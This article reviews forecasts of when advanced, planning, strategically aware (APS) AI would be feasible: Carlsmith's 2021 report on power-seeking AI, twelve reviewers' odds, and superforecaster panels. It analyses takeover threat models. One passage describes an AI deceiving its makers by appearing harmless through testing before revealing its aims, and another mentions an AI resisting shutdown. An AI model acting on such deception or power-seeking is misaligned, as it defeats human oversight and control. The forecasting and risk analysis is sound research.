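# Forecasts of when advanced, planning, strategically aware (APS) AI would arrive, and how they have fared

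## What is an APS system, and what exactly was forecast?

An APS system is an artificial intelligence (AI) system with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Roughly, it outperforms the best humans at work that brings power, acts on plans it makes using a model of the world, and has a good enough model to predict what gaining or losing power would lead to. The term comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report on whether humanity could permanently lose control to AI. Carlsmith gave a 65 percent chance that building APS systems would become possible and affordable by 2070. Invited reviewers and people with strong forecasting records later gave their own odds on the same premise, so the wording of that premise matters.

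Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, as part of a project on the big questions behind its funding. He posted the announcement, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), on 28 April and said the views in it were personal and unstable, not those of the institution. A preprint followed in June 2022. He chose the year 2070, rather than deriving it from a model, because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified. He noted that the main arguments do not depend on the systems arriving in any particular period.

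The argument has six premises, each with a probability conditional on the ones before it. By 2070, building APS systems will become possible and financially feasible (65 percent). There will be strong incentives to build them (80 percent). It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive enough to deploy (40 percent). Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 percent). This power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless (40 percent). That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, a drastic and lasting loss of what the human future could have been worth (95 percent). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5 percent. Only the first two premises, on timelines and incentives, bear on when APS systems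 might arrive.

### Advanced capability

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that, when performed at an advanced level, grant significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion or manipulation, and business, military or political strategy. He wanted to pick out systems whose attempts to gain power would, at least in aggregate, be worth taking seriously as a threat to human control.

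The words "some set" make the capability standard fairly low. A system does not have to excel at everything on the list, and Carlsmith explicitly set the standard below "human-level AI", superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he found people using in several incompatible ways. He accepted that some qualifying systems might not be very threatening. If he had wanted a sharper threshold, he would have chosen the level of automation at which unaided machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. He did not use it because the danger he had in mind could arise earlier. The APS standard is lower than AGI only in capability, since an APS system must also plan and be strategically aware, which definitions of AGI do not always require.

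A second clause makes the definition stricter again, because the system should also be enough to automate the tasks in question almost fully. A program might write more persuasive messages than any professional campaigner but still need staff to choose the audience, run the campaign and react when the news changes. It would outperform humans at one part of persuasion without automating persuasion. Carlsmith did not specify how much of a job counts as the "task", so two people who agree on every fact about a system could still disagree on whether it qualifies.

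He also allowed an APS system to consist of many smaller systems interacting. Any assessment should therefore cover the whole assembly, which may include several models and the software that connects them, and a weakness in one component does not disqualify the rest.

The phrase "today's world" is also imprecise. As Carlsmith acknowledged, which skills bring power depends on the social and technological setting. A skill that machines have made widely available may no longer bring much power. Carlsmith accepted the imprecision and told readers who wanted a tighter definition to use one.

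### Agentic planning

An agentic planner has objectives and uses models of the world, which link actions to outcomes, to plan how to reach them. It chooses actions whose outcomes score well by its own criteria, then carries them out. Carlsmith's standard example is everyday human planning, such as planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down.

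People dispute whether human minds literally work like this, and Carlsmith did not want the definition to depend on the answer. Under his definition, a system qualifies if its internal processes are close enough to that description, at some level of abstraction, to justify the same predictions about its behaviour. The system can use any algorithm and represent what it knows in any way. A language model that "only predicts the next word" could therefore still count as a planner, if there are good grounds for predicting its behaviour as though it had objectives and a model of the world.

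This sensibly avoids an old argument, but similarity to human planning comes in degrees, and Carlsmith didn't say how much is needed to count as planning. He named unclear concepts in this area as one of the most likely ways that arguments like his could mislead.

The definition leaves out much of what people associate with the word "agent". The planner does not need to have an explicit objective function (a formula that scores outcomes), maximise expected utility, modify itself or keep learning after training. Its goals can be complicated, short-term or changeable. It does not need to plan in every situation, and it may be hard to tell whether it is planning at all. A system that can only answer questions can still qualify. A system that has no aims of its own between jobs, and plans only when somebody gives it a task, is an agentic planner while it works on that task.

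By this standard, some AI systems were already planners in 2021. They include AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, and MuZero, a later DeepMind system that learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves. Carlsmith thought that various self-driving cars qualified too. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill do not qualify. He was unsure about AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft with complex strategies over long stretches, because it was unclear whether anything in the program came close to representing the long-term results of its actions. He was also unsure about GPT-3, OpenAI's text-predicting model of 2020. Such a model might do something like planning as it composes a passage, even if the finished text doesn't show it.

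Writing out a plan does not make a model an agentic planner. If someone prompts a GPT-3-like system for a business plan, the system does not use the plan it writes to choose its own actions in pursuit of an objective, however good the plan is.

### Strategic awareness

A planning system is strategically aware if the models it plans with are broad and well informed enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping different forms of power over humans and the real-world environment. Carlsmith's rough test is whether those models would let the system predict, about as well as humans can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

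AlphaGo plans, but it isn't strategically aware because its model of the world covers only the Go board. In Carlsmith's view, self-driving cars aren't strategically aware either, since they combine a simple map for choosing routes with short-range predictions of traffic. A language model could have detailed knowledge of human affairs and still not qualify if it didn't use that knowledge to make plans.

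Strategic awareness requires understanding but not motive, so a system that knows what extra computing power would do for it is strategically aware even if it never tries to get any. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a talk from March 2022, Carlsmith explained why he needed all three properties. Advanced capability makes a system dangerous if it goes wrong. Planning and strategic awareness raise the worry about power-seeking, because a system can respond to the usefulness of power only if it pursues objectives and can recognise that power would serve them.

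Paraphrases of the definition tend to change its meaning. Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) paired each of Carlsmith's properties with a similar idea from the wider literature, and noted that the two sets of claims were closely related but not identical. A system could meet one definition and not the other, so evidence about Hadshar's versions bears only indirectly on the APS definition. In place of strategic awareness, Hadshar used situational awareness, which means that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or deployment. A model could recognise a test and still have a poor grasp of what control over money or computers would bring. In place of agentic planning, Hadshar used the consistent pursuit of goals over long periods, whereas Carlsmith's definition allows for episodic planning. Hadshar's capability threshold was human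 level or above on many important tasks, while Carlsmith's was above the best humans on some set of tasks.

### Feasible, incentivised, deployed

The timelines premise is about whether people could build an APS system. It would be true even if nobody ever built one, as long as engineers knew how to and somebody could afford it. Carlsmith named no price, so it is unclear whether a project that only a government or a very large company could afford would count. He gave this premise a probability of 65 percent, drawing on Open Philanthropy's studies of AI progress and on expert and personal opinion.

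The incentives premise is that, if it is feasible to build APS systems, there will be strong incentives to do so. Carlsmith used "incentives" broadly. In his example, if people will pay a lot for tables, and the cheapest way to make one is from flammable wood, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every customer would be just as happy with a fireproof one. Developers could have incentives to build APS systems because planning and strategic awareness are useful or because, as with the tables, the most efficient ways to automate some valuable task happen to produce such systems. APS systems could also arise as a by-product of making AI more sophisticated. Carlsmith gave most weight to usefulness.

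Carlsmith's remaining 20 percent went mainly to the possibility that combining planning with strategic awareness is not very useful, and that modular or specialised systems would do the tasks instead. This possibility is limited because several systems working together can count as an APS system. Carlsmith imagined automating a chief executive's long-term strategy with one system that proposes plans, another that predicts their effect on earnings, a third that predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth that breaks them into sub-tasks. None of these systems has the goal of running the company well, but together they amount to a strategically aware planner. A modular economy therefore counts against the premise only if the modules do not add up to an APS system.

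When Carlsmith first states the premise, it is about incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems, but in the later passage where he assigns it 80 percent, the incentives are only to build them. It is safer to read the 80 percent as a claim about incentives to build.

Multiplying Carlsmith's two 2021 estimates gives a 52 percent chance (0.65 × 0.80) that by 2070 APS systems would be both feasible and strongly incentivised. The same estimates give a 13 percent chance that they would be feasible without strong incentives, and a 35 percent chance that they would not be feasible. The 52 percent covers only feasibility and incentives, not whether anyone builds an APS system. A ban or caution could hold back developers with strong commercial incentives, and, as Carlsmith pointed out, somebody might build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive.

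Deployment is a further step, which Carlsmith treats as the point where a system leaves development and testing and gains influence in the real world, including through people who follow its instructions. He gave deployment no separate probability. The phrase "deployed APS systems" appears in his fourth premise, but the 65 percent he gave there is the probability that such systems would seek power and do a trillion dollars of damage, given the first three premises.

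His numbers do limit the chance that APS systems will be in use by 2070. It is at least about 13.5 percent (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65), the probability that the first four premises are all true, because all those scenarios include APS systems in use. It is at most 65 percent, because a system can't be deployed unless it is possible to build. That range is too wide to serve as a forecast, and quoting 65 percent as the chance that the world will have such systems treats the upper limit as an estimate.

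The timelines claim is about what could happen, but it is easy to misread as a claim about what will happen, and two restatements word it that way. The Alignment Newsletter (2021), a weekly digest of research on making AI systems behave as intended, opened its summary of the argument by stating that "we will likely build" highly capable, agentic systems. Hadshar's version of the timelines claim is that the relevant systems "will be developed".

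### The limits of the wording, and AI in 2021

Carlsmith did not think he had formulated the premises precisely enough to settle bets in a prediction market. He wanted readers to treat the numbers as very tentative, and gave them because phrases like "significant risk" are even less informative. He encouraged others to write more precise versions of the premises, but warned that too much precision can exclude relevant scenarios. He also conceded that people who disagree about a premise may have different things in mind, so forecasters' odds may differ partly because they interpret the definition differently.

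Long-range forecasts are often stated too loosely for anyone to judge their accuracy. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked at past exercises with horizons of ten years or more and found it difficult to learn much from them, partly for this reason. The timelines premise also leaves unclear how many tasks make a set, how much of the work counts as full automation, how closely a system must resemble a planner, and who must be able to afford it. These gaps make it hard to classify systems that fall between two clear cases: AlphaGo, which is not an APS system, and a machine that outdid the best scientists, strategists and persuaders and took account in its plans of the people who might switch it off, which would be one.

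Those difficult cases hardly arose in 2021. Carlsmith judged the AI systems of the day to be "some combination of non-agentic-planning and strategically unaware". Game-playing programs planned, but only within the narrow settings of their games. GPT-3 had learned a lot about the real world, including some basic medicine, but its output gave no clear sign that it used this knowledge to plan. Carlsmith thought this pattern partly reflected what developers were able to build, and that it might also indicate which kinds of system would matter most economically. He did not separately judge whether any 2021 system had advanced capabilities, and did not need to, since a system that lacks either planning or strategic awareness fails the definition however skilled it is. To meet the definition, a later system, or several systems working as one, would have to plan using a broad model of the world and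 outperform the best humans at work that confers power.

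## What odds did Carlsmith and his invited reviewers give?

Carlsmith spent only a few paragraphs on his 65 percent estimate. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, challenged him on it in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). Carlsmith replied that he was relying mostly on other people's work for timelines and hoped to form his own view later. Twelve reviewers, including Soares, published their own odds on the timelines premise, ranging from 10 percent to more than 99 percent. The reviewers disagreed about how fast AI would progress and about what an APS system is.

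### The basis of the 65 percent

Carlsmith relied most on research from Open Philanthropy. Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, built a model in 2020 that uses the human brain as a guide to how much computing power advanced AI needs, and extrapolates trends in machine learning to estimate when developers could afford it. The model gave a more than 65 percent chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Carlsmith also referred readers to work by David Roodman and Tom Davidson, but took no numbers from either.

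Carlsmith added two outside sources. In mid-April 2021, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, gave a median 54 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Their median date for the first publicly known AGI was 2038. Each question used its own definition. Both dates are about three decades before 2070, so the same forecasters would presumably have given odds well above 54 percent for 2070.

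The other source was a 2017 survey of AI experts, who were less confident and less consistent. Their median probability that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066 was above 30 percent or above 50 percent, depending on how the researchers asked. For "full automation of labor" by 2066, the median was 3 or 10 percent, even though machines that do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. Carlsmith advised against giving the specific numbers much weight.

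Most of these milestones require more capability than an APS system needs. Machines that did every task better than people would also run companies and military campaigns, which seems hard to do without planning and a fair understanding of power. The odds of APS systems by 2070 should therefore be at least as high as the odds of full human-level AI, and probably higher. On this reasoning 65 percent looks cautious, because it is about the same as the probability in Cotra's model for a more demanding milestone.

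The comparison isn't exact, because many specialised tools could together transform the world without any of them planning or understanding power. Transformative AI could therefore exist without APS systems. The criteria for the two Metaculus questions also didn't cover planning or an understanding of power. Carlsmith did not say how he adjusted for any of these differences.

Carlsmith explained more of his reasoning about the other 35 percent in his replies to Soares. He thought some crucial task might turn out to be very hard despite impressive progress elsewhere. He compared AI to brain emulation, the reproduction of a human brain in software. He found it plausible that after more than fifty years of good neuroscience, researchers were less than halfway there, because the brain is hard to understand and the work takes a great deal of data-gathering. He did not factor the chance that society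 might collapse first into his estimate.

Carlsmith could imagine giving a probability somewhat below 65 percent, but he called anything under about 10 percent "weirdly confident". He did not think the difficulty of such forecasts justified assuming a very low probability.

### The twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy approached some reviewers because they had well-developed views that were more pessimistic or more optimistic than Carlsmith's, and others to learn how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. A few came through the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford. Open Philanthropy did not prioritize mainstream machine-learning researchers, so the group's median does not measure expert opinion.

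Among the named reviewers, Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are philosophers. Ben Garfinkel works on AI governance, Neel Nanda on AI safety, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on forecasting AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner had studied economics and said he was less familiar with the AI debate. Of the two anonymous reviewers, one was a software engineer on an AI research team and the other an academic computer scientist. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to publish it. Lifland's review was added to the published set in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023, so they may have seen AI progress that the others had not.

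Most reviewers answered Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which asked for rough subjective probabilities on claims that Open Philanthropy admitted were imprecise. A footnote explained these probabilities in terms of bets. Someone who thinks an event is less than 10 percent likely would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on 1 than if the event happens.

All figures in the table are percentages. The incentives column gives probabilities assuming the timelines premise is true, and "both" is the product of the two columns. The last column gives each person's overall probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Some people did not calculate this by multiplying the probabilities of the premises.

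| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Both | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 8 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 24 | 0.4 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 44 | 3.5 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 59 | 30 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 33 | 9 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 49 | 12 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 15 | 0.00002 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 69 | 65 |
| Soares | 85 | none given | – | over 77 |
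| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 45 | 2 |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99 | 50 | about 50 | under 0.001 |
| *Carlsmith* | *65* | *80* | *52* | *5* |

The reviewers' median on timelines is 70 percent, slightly above Carlsmith's figure. Among the eleven who answered on both timelines and incentives, the median for the two premises together is 44 percent, below his 52. Only Lifland's and Kokotajlo's combined figures are higher than his. Soares gave no figure for incentives because he used a shorter version of the argument that goes straight from feasibility to the difficulty of making the systems safe.

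The low answers on incentives explain the change. Thorstad gave 20 percent, and Nanda and both anonymous reviewers gave 50. Thorstad's combined figure is therefore lower than Aschenbrenner's or Garfinkel's, although he thought APS systems were far more likely to be feasible. Anonymous 2 was apparently almost certain that APS systems would be feasible, but their combined figure is still within about two percentage points of Carlsmith's.

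The reviewers read Carlsmith's report before answering, and his numbers probably influenced theirs. Lifland and Nanda gave exactly his 65 percent on timelines, and four reviewers gave exactly his 80 percent on incentives. Aschenbrenner wrote that the 80 percent "seems right to me". The four matching answers are probably weaker evidence for 80 percent than four independent estimates would be.

### Are APS systems harder to build than human-level AI?

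If an APS system is something less than human-level AI, 65 percent seems low. But Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, gave 25 percent. He expected APS systems to come later than other extremely capable AI, and thought them substantially less likely by 2070 than human-level AI in general. He thought most of the difficulty was in strategic awareness, which he took to involve long-range planning, and he expected that to be "much harder than e.g. human-level language models".

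Aschenbrenner had in mind the demanding planning an AI would need to deceive its makers. It would have to seem harmless through extensive testing and widespread use, while other AI systems did the same, before revealing its real aims. Carlsmith agreed that the planning would probably have to be sophisticated and that a human-level language model would not necessarily be capable of it. But he was forecasting more advanced systems than that, and he did not think they would need to coordinate.

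Part of this disagreement is about the definition. Aschenbrenner said he found the line between agentic planning and strategic awareness a bit fuzzy. Carlsmith's test for strategic awareness requires roughly human-level ability, and few people could keep up an elaborate deception for years. If the 25 percent forecast was for AI that could plan and hide its intentions over many years, that AI would be harder to build than the definition requires.

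Aschenbrenner's point about the order of events doesn't depend on this reading. Developers might build AI that is very good at science or persuasion before they build AI that plans with a broad understanding of the world. He thought the order also mattered for safety, because people would have more experience and many other AI tools by the time APS systems arrived. He said he was not an expert on timelines and wished Carlsmith had described the AI he expected before APS systems.

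Garfinkel gave 30 percent and didn't argue separately for the number, but his comments in the Open Philanthropy questionnaire suggest one way to arrive at a low figure. He noted that most of the tasks on Carlsmith's list take more than one person. Developing the International Space Station, for example, took thousands of people with different skills and many pieces of software. Automating engineering in that sense means replacing the whole network of people and software, which is much harder than outperforming the best engineer.

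Garfinkel expected that AI would also do such work through many distinct parts, and wondered whether the definition should exclude a loose network of thousands of separate models. Carlsmith's definition includes such a network, and he did not want readers to conclude that a modular AI economy would have none of the problems he described. A forecaster who imagines one model doing all the work will probably expect APS AI to arrive later than someone who counts a network of models.

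Garfinkel also proposed defining an APS system more simply, as one that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it very significant, lasting power over its users. Carlsmith objected that he had defined advanced capability relative to the world of 2021 so that a system could still qualify even if stronger defences later kept it from gaining much power. He also wanted to exclude systems that can produce plans but don't use them to pursue objectives. They also disagreed about what counts as planning, but both definitions require the system to understand what its actions would lead to.

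Wallace's 10 percent is the lowest of the twelve and borders on what Carlsmith called weirdly confident. Wallace suspected that learning to build APS systems at all would be closely connected with learning how an AI's goals and motivations work. He doubted that people would teach AI its goals through anything as crude as training data.

This is mainly a point about safety, but it also affects timelines. Developers in 2021 could often train a system to do a task without understanding how the system did it. If building an APS system requires understanding its motivations, more training of the same kind won't produce one, and researchers would first need a scientific advance whose timing is hard to predict. Kokotajlo, by contrast, thought that scaling up existing methods would probably be enough.

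### Kokotajlo and the case from computing power

Kokotajlo gave a 77 percent chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, and his median date was 2030. He thus gave 50 percent to their becoming feasible by 2030, 27 percent to the following forty years, and 23 percent to later or never.

In a comment on the draft report Carlsmith had posted, Kokotajlo also gave 60 percent by 2035 and called anything below 30 percent unreasonable. His figures rise steeply to 50 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2035, then more slowly to 77 percent by 2070. If 2035 passed without APS systems, these figures would imply only about a 43 percent chance of getting them by 2070 (17 of the remaining 40 points).

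A curve like this makes sense if the forecast depends on a burst of spending on computing power. Kokotajlo later recalled that he had changed each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he thought right and got a median of about 2030. He and Carlsmith had therefore used the same model but reached very different expectations for the near term.

To make his case, Kokotajlo imagined what developers could do with a trillion times as much computing power as they had in 2020, but only the ideas of that time. He extrapolated existing trends in how models improve with size. He also noted that larger models had begun to show new abilities, such as picking up a task from a few examples, and expected more of these as models grew.

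He then argued that anyone who sees an 80 percent chance that twelve factors of ten would be enough should see at least a 40 percent chance that six would be. To go lower, they would have to be very sure they could tell apart two similar and equally outlandish hypothetical cases. He thought developers could cover five or six factors of ten in a decade because their spending was rising so quickly.

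Kokotajlo thought this method would not have produced false alarms in earlier decades. Before 2010 there were no such scaling trends to extrapolate, and computing power for training was growing only 10- to 100-fold per decade. He allowed that somebody very astute might have started to get short timelines from the method around 2015.

Carlsmith gave a 65 percent chance that twelve factors of ten would be enough and a 25 percent chance that six would. Kokotajlo took this to imply roughly a 20 percent chance of APS systems by 2030, which Carlsmith did not dispute. Kokotajlo's own estimate was 50 percent. Their figures for 2070 are only 12 points apart, so asking about 2070 alone misses most of their disagreement. Kokotajlo thought the gap between 20 and 50 percent made little difference to what anyone should do, but Carlsmith thought it could matter a good deal, especially if an early arrival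 is more dangerous.

Both expected models to keep improving over at least the next few tenfold increases in scale. They were less sure what the improvement would amount to, since a model could become superb at predicting text and passing multiple-choice tests without becoming an APS system. Carlsmith cited DeepMind's finding that scale helped its large language model Gopher less with mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense than with other subjects. He acknowledged that other results on mathematics and logic were relevant too.

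### Soares and the missing obstacles

Soares gave 85 percent, and his reasoning relied less on computing power. He thought AI had plausibly come further between 1970 and 2021 than it still had to go. Fifteen years earlier, people had said AGI was far off because computers could not recognise images, play Go or write simple programs. Computers had since learned to do almost all of those things, and he found that people now struggled to name new examples. Computers still could not program or prove theorems well, but he expected them to do both only just before AGI.

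Soares concluded that he could no longer rule out AGI arriving soon, though he did not conclude that it was imminent. He accepted that the world can look much the same whether a technology is close or still a little way off. If AGI arrived in twenty years, ten or even two, he thought he would have no grounds to complain that something else should have happened first. He had also tried to adjust his expectations until good and bad surprises about AI came equally often, and ended up expecting a lot of progress. Cotra's model seemed conservative to him because he doubted that human-level intelligence requires as much computation as the brain uses.

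Carlsmith was sympathetic but gave less weight to the lack of identified obstacles. Engineers can list what stands in the way of a very fast interstellar spacecraft because they understand the technology well enough to work out what fuel and materials it would need. He did not think anyone understood AI well enough to recognise the equivalent obstacles.

He also pointed out that people do a huge number of things that AI could not yet do. AGI could be close only if AI masters most of them at nearly the same time, but in Cotra's view, AI learns short tasks well before long ones. Soares thought AI might master the remaining tasks quickly after one or two more key insights.

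Rohin Shah, summarising the exchange for the Alignment Newsletter, found it hard to turn Soares's shorter timelines into concrete disagreements with the report because the two arguments were structured so differently. Soares also used his own concept, roughly AI that can reason at enough length and depth to reach extremely dangerous technologies such as advanced nanotechnology, which he considered broader than Carlsmith's. He thought any AI able to design a device that works in the real world must already be planning in some sense, and he did not think strategic awareness mattered much.

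Soares's standard for capability, though, seems far higher. An AI system could outperform the best military strategists, and so have advanced capability, without being able to invent nanotechnology. Carlsmith said he would be open to a bet if Soares really had 85 percent on "a pretty demanding conception of AGI", but wanted to work out his own timelines first. If Soares did mean something that demanding, he and Carlsmith disagreed about AI progress by more than the 20 points between their answers.

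### Near certainty, and the wording of the definition

Anonymous 2 gave more than 99 percent, and may have meant more than 99.99. On a strict reading of the definition, which requires almost full automation of a task such as scientific research, this looks overconfident. It is hard to be that sure about the results of fifty years of research. The figure is easier to understand if the reviewer read the definition loosely, so that software not far beyond that of 2021 would qualify. This is a guess, but Anonymous 2 was hesitant about the definition and wanted Carlsmith to say more about the technology that would surround APS systems.

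Thorstad also wanted a clearer account of agentic planning and of how broad strategic awareness has to be, and Lifland asked what strategic awareness meant. With Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel and Anonymous 2, five of the twelve reviewers had doubts about the definition, not counting Soares, who set it aside. Their odds ranged from 25 percent to more than 99 percent, so the unclear wording did not move everyone's odds in the same direction.

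### Early arrival and the risk of catastrophe

Kokotajlo and Soares thought that an early arrival would make catastrophe more likely. Soares said humanity's chances would be much better if AGI came after 2070. Kokotajlo put the risk at about 50 percent if APS systems arrived by 2035, because there would be less time for safety research and for governments to react. He used this to challenge Carlsmith's overall figure of 5 percent, arguing that even a 10 percent chance of APS systems by 2035, multiplied by the 50 percent risk, would give a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by that date. Carlsmith rejected the 50 percent estimate.

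People in the group who gave high odds on timelines did not reliably give high odds on catastrophe. Thorstad gave 75 percent on timelines and 0.00002 percent on catastrophe. He gave a 0.1 percent chance that safe APS systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that people would still want to deploy, and a 0.5 percent chance that any serious failure would grow until humanity lost power for good. Raising his timelines estimate to 100 percent would leave the risk at about 0.00003 percent. The two anonymous reviewers also gave very high odds on timelines and low odds on catastrophe. Carlsmith, Nanda and Lifland all gave 65 percent on timelines, but their estimates for catastrophe were 5, 9 and 30 percent.

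Wallace's answers most clearly combine long timelines with a high risk if APS systems are built. His overall risk estimate was only 2 percent, largely because he doubted that anyone would be able to build APS systems by 2070. If they could, his other answers imply about a 17 percent chance that AI would permanently disempower humanity by then (0.80 × 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.75). The same calculation with Carlsmith's numbers gives about 8 percent.

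## Why did superforecasters rate APS systems twice as likely as AGI?

In May 2023, a panel of superforecasters, people selected for accurate forecasts on shorter-run questions, gave an 80 percent chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and a 40 percent chance that AGI would exist by then. Much of the gap comes from the questions' different requirements. An APS system only has to be possible to build, and to beat the best people at some kind of work that brings power. AGI had to exist, and be able to replace human labour in general cheaply or change the world as much as that would. But other superforecasters gave only 13 percent to almost the same definition of AGI, so wording can't explain all the differences between the forecasts.

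### The Good Judgment forecasts

The forecasting company Good Judgment ran the panel. The project began in 2022 with the Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding when FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for forecasts on Carlsmith's premises and on AGI.

Twenty-one superforecasters answered first, in September 2022, each working alone. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. All 21 filled in much the same questionnaire as Carlsmith's invited reviewers.

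The superforecasters' odds on the timelines premise ranged from 5 to 91.5 percent, with a median of 67.5, close to Carlsmith's 65. Only five of them were near the median, between 60 and 70 percent, while nine gave 80 or more and seven gave 35 or less. Knowledge of AI doesn't explain the disagreement, since the experts' answers ranged from 9 to 91.5 percent and the non-experts' from 5 to 90.

The median on the incentives premise was 85 percent. Some of the people who most doubted that APS systems would be feasible were sure that there would be strong incentives to build them if they were. One expert, for example, gave 10 percent on timelines and 100 percent on incentives. Multiplying the two medians gives 57 percent for both premises together, but multiplying each person's own answers and then taking the median gives 42 percent, which is close to the invited reviewers' 44 percent and below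 Carlsmith's 52 percent.

Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where superforecasters could challenge each other and revise their answers. Others joined at this stage, and everyone could update their answers a final time in May 2023. The final medians were 80 percent on timelines and 90 percent on incentives. Discussion, the new members, and events such as OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, between the first and last rounds, may each have raised the numbers.

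The panel was not especially alarmed about AI and put the overall chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 1 percent. It gave a 58 percent chance, against Carlsmith's 40, that safe APS systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that people would still want to deploy. But its estimates for the remaining premises were far lower than his: 25 percent against 65 for trillion-dollar failures, 5 against 40 for permanent human disempowerment, and 40 against 95 for that disempowerment being an existential catastrophe.

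The same project's figures for AGI were 12 percent by 2043, 40 percent by 2070 and 60 percent by 2100. The panel therefore thought AGI by 2100 was less likely than APS systems by 2070, which suggests it didn't expect AGI to follow within a few years of the first feasible APS system.

### What the two questions asked

The AGI definition came almost word for word from a Future Fund competition. In September 2022 Nick Beckstead, who then worked at the fund, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that would change its assumptions about AI. He described a world in which computer programs can do any human's job for $25 an hour or less, and AI runs whole companies, including their management. AGI would count as developed once AI systems powered an equally profound transformation.

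The timelines premise requires only that APS systems be feasible, whereas AGI in Beckstead's sense has to exist and is judged by its effects as well as its abilities. A ban on building powerful AI would lower the odds of AGI without making APS systems less feasible. Slow adoption by businesses could do the same.

The AGI definition is also broader, although the two overlap more than they seem to. Beckstead did not require AI to replace literally every job, and thought that AI able to automate science and technology would probably count. Carlsmith's list of powerful tasks also includes scientific research, so an APS system that automated most of science would probably meet both definitions if people used it widely. To explain the gap between the two forecasts, a forecaster has to imagine APS systems that fall short of this, such as ones that outdo the best hackers or propagandists but leave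 most of the economy much as it was, or ones that are feasible but hardly used.

The APS definition may have looked easier to meet in summary. The questionnaire given to Aschenbrenner and other invited reviewers summarized it without Carlsmith's condition about almost full automation, and the superforecasters' questionnaire was very similar. Anyone who relied on such a summary without keeping the full report in mind could have counted an AI system as APS if it outperformed people at one part of a job while people did the rest.

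Requiring planning and strategic awareness should make APS systems less likely, but it probably makes little difference here, since AI managers running whole companies would need both. If AGI always meant that APS systems were feasible, the panel's figures would suggest about a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2070 given feasible APS systems (40 divided by 80). This is only a rough guide, because the medians on the two questions may come from different people. Weak incentives don't seem to explain the gap either, since the panel gave strong incentives a 90 percent chance.

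One of the AI experts was unsure what strategic awareness meant and gave separate forecasts for two definitions. The two timeline forecasts averaged 91.5 percent, so neither can have been below 83 percent, and they differed by at most 17 points. That is much less than the 40-point gap between APS systems and AGI. But this is only one forecaster, who was already close to certain, so it is weak evidence about the others.

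Carlsmith thought the panel's two figures were technically compatible but left open whether the definitions justified such a large gap. The definitions clearly justify a higher figure for APS systems, but it is much less clear that they justify one twice as high. Forecasts from another group also suggest that answers to questions like these are quite unstable.

### Four milestones in one tournament

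The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) over four months in 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants worked first alone and then in teams, and wrote out their reasons. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares their answers on several milestones.

The superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060. This meant a single system that could do four things:

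- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation in which the judges try hard to expose the machine
- answer questions well across many fields of expertise
- solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters answered questions about two more demanding milestones. They gave a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070, using a shortened version of Beckstead's definition. They gave a 3.75 percent chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined here as a year in which world output is more than 15 percent above the highest level of any earlier year.

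The odds by 2070 were therefore at least 50 percent, 13 percent or less than 4 percent, depending on the milestone. Most of these differences make sense. A system could pass all four tests for advanced AI and have little effect on the economy. AI could also replace a great deal of human labour without pushing world growth to 15 percent, if factories, energy or regulation held it back. Quoting the 3.75 percent as the superforecasters' view of "advanced AI" in the ordinary sense badly misrepresents what they thought.

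The teams' written reasons for long timelines also help explain why they gave broad milestones such low odds. Some forecasters thought getting AI to generalise would be hard and that the last part of the problem might be the hardest. If so, AI could excel at some tasks and fail at others for a long period, which is enough for an APS system but not for AGI. They also mentioned shortages of training data, recessions, wars and deliberate slowdowns.

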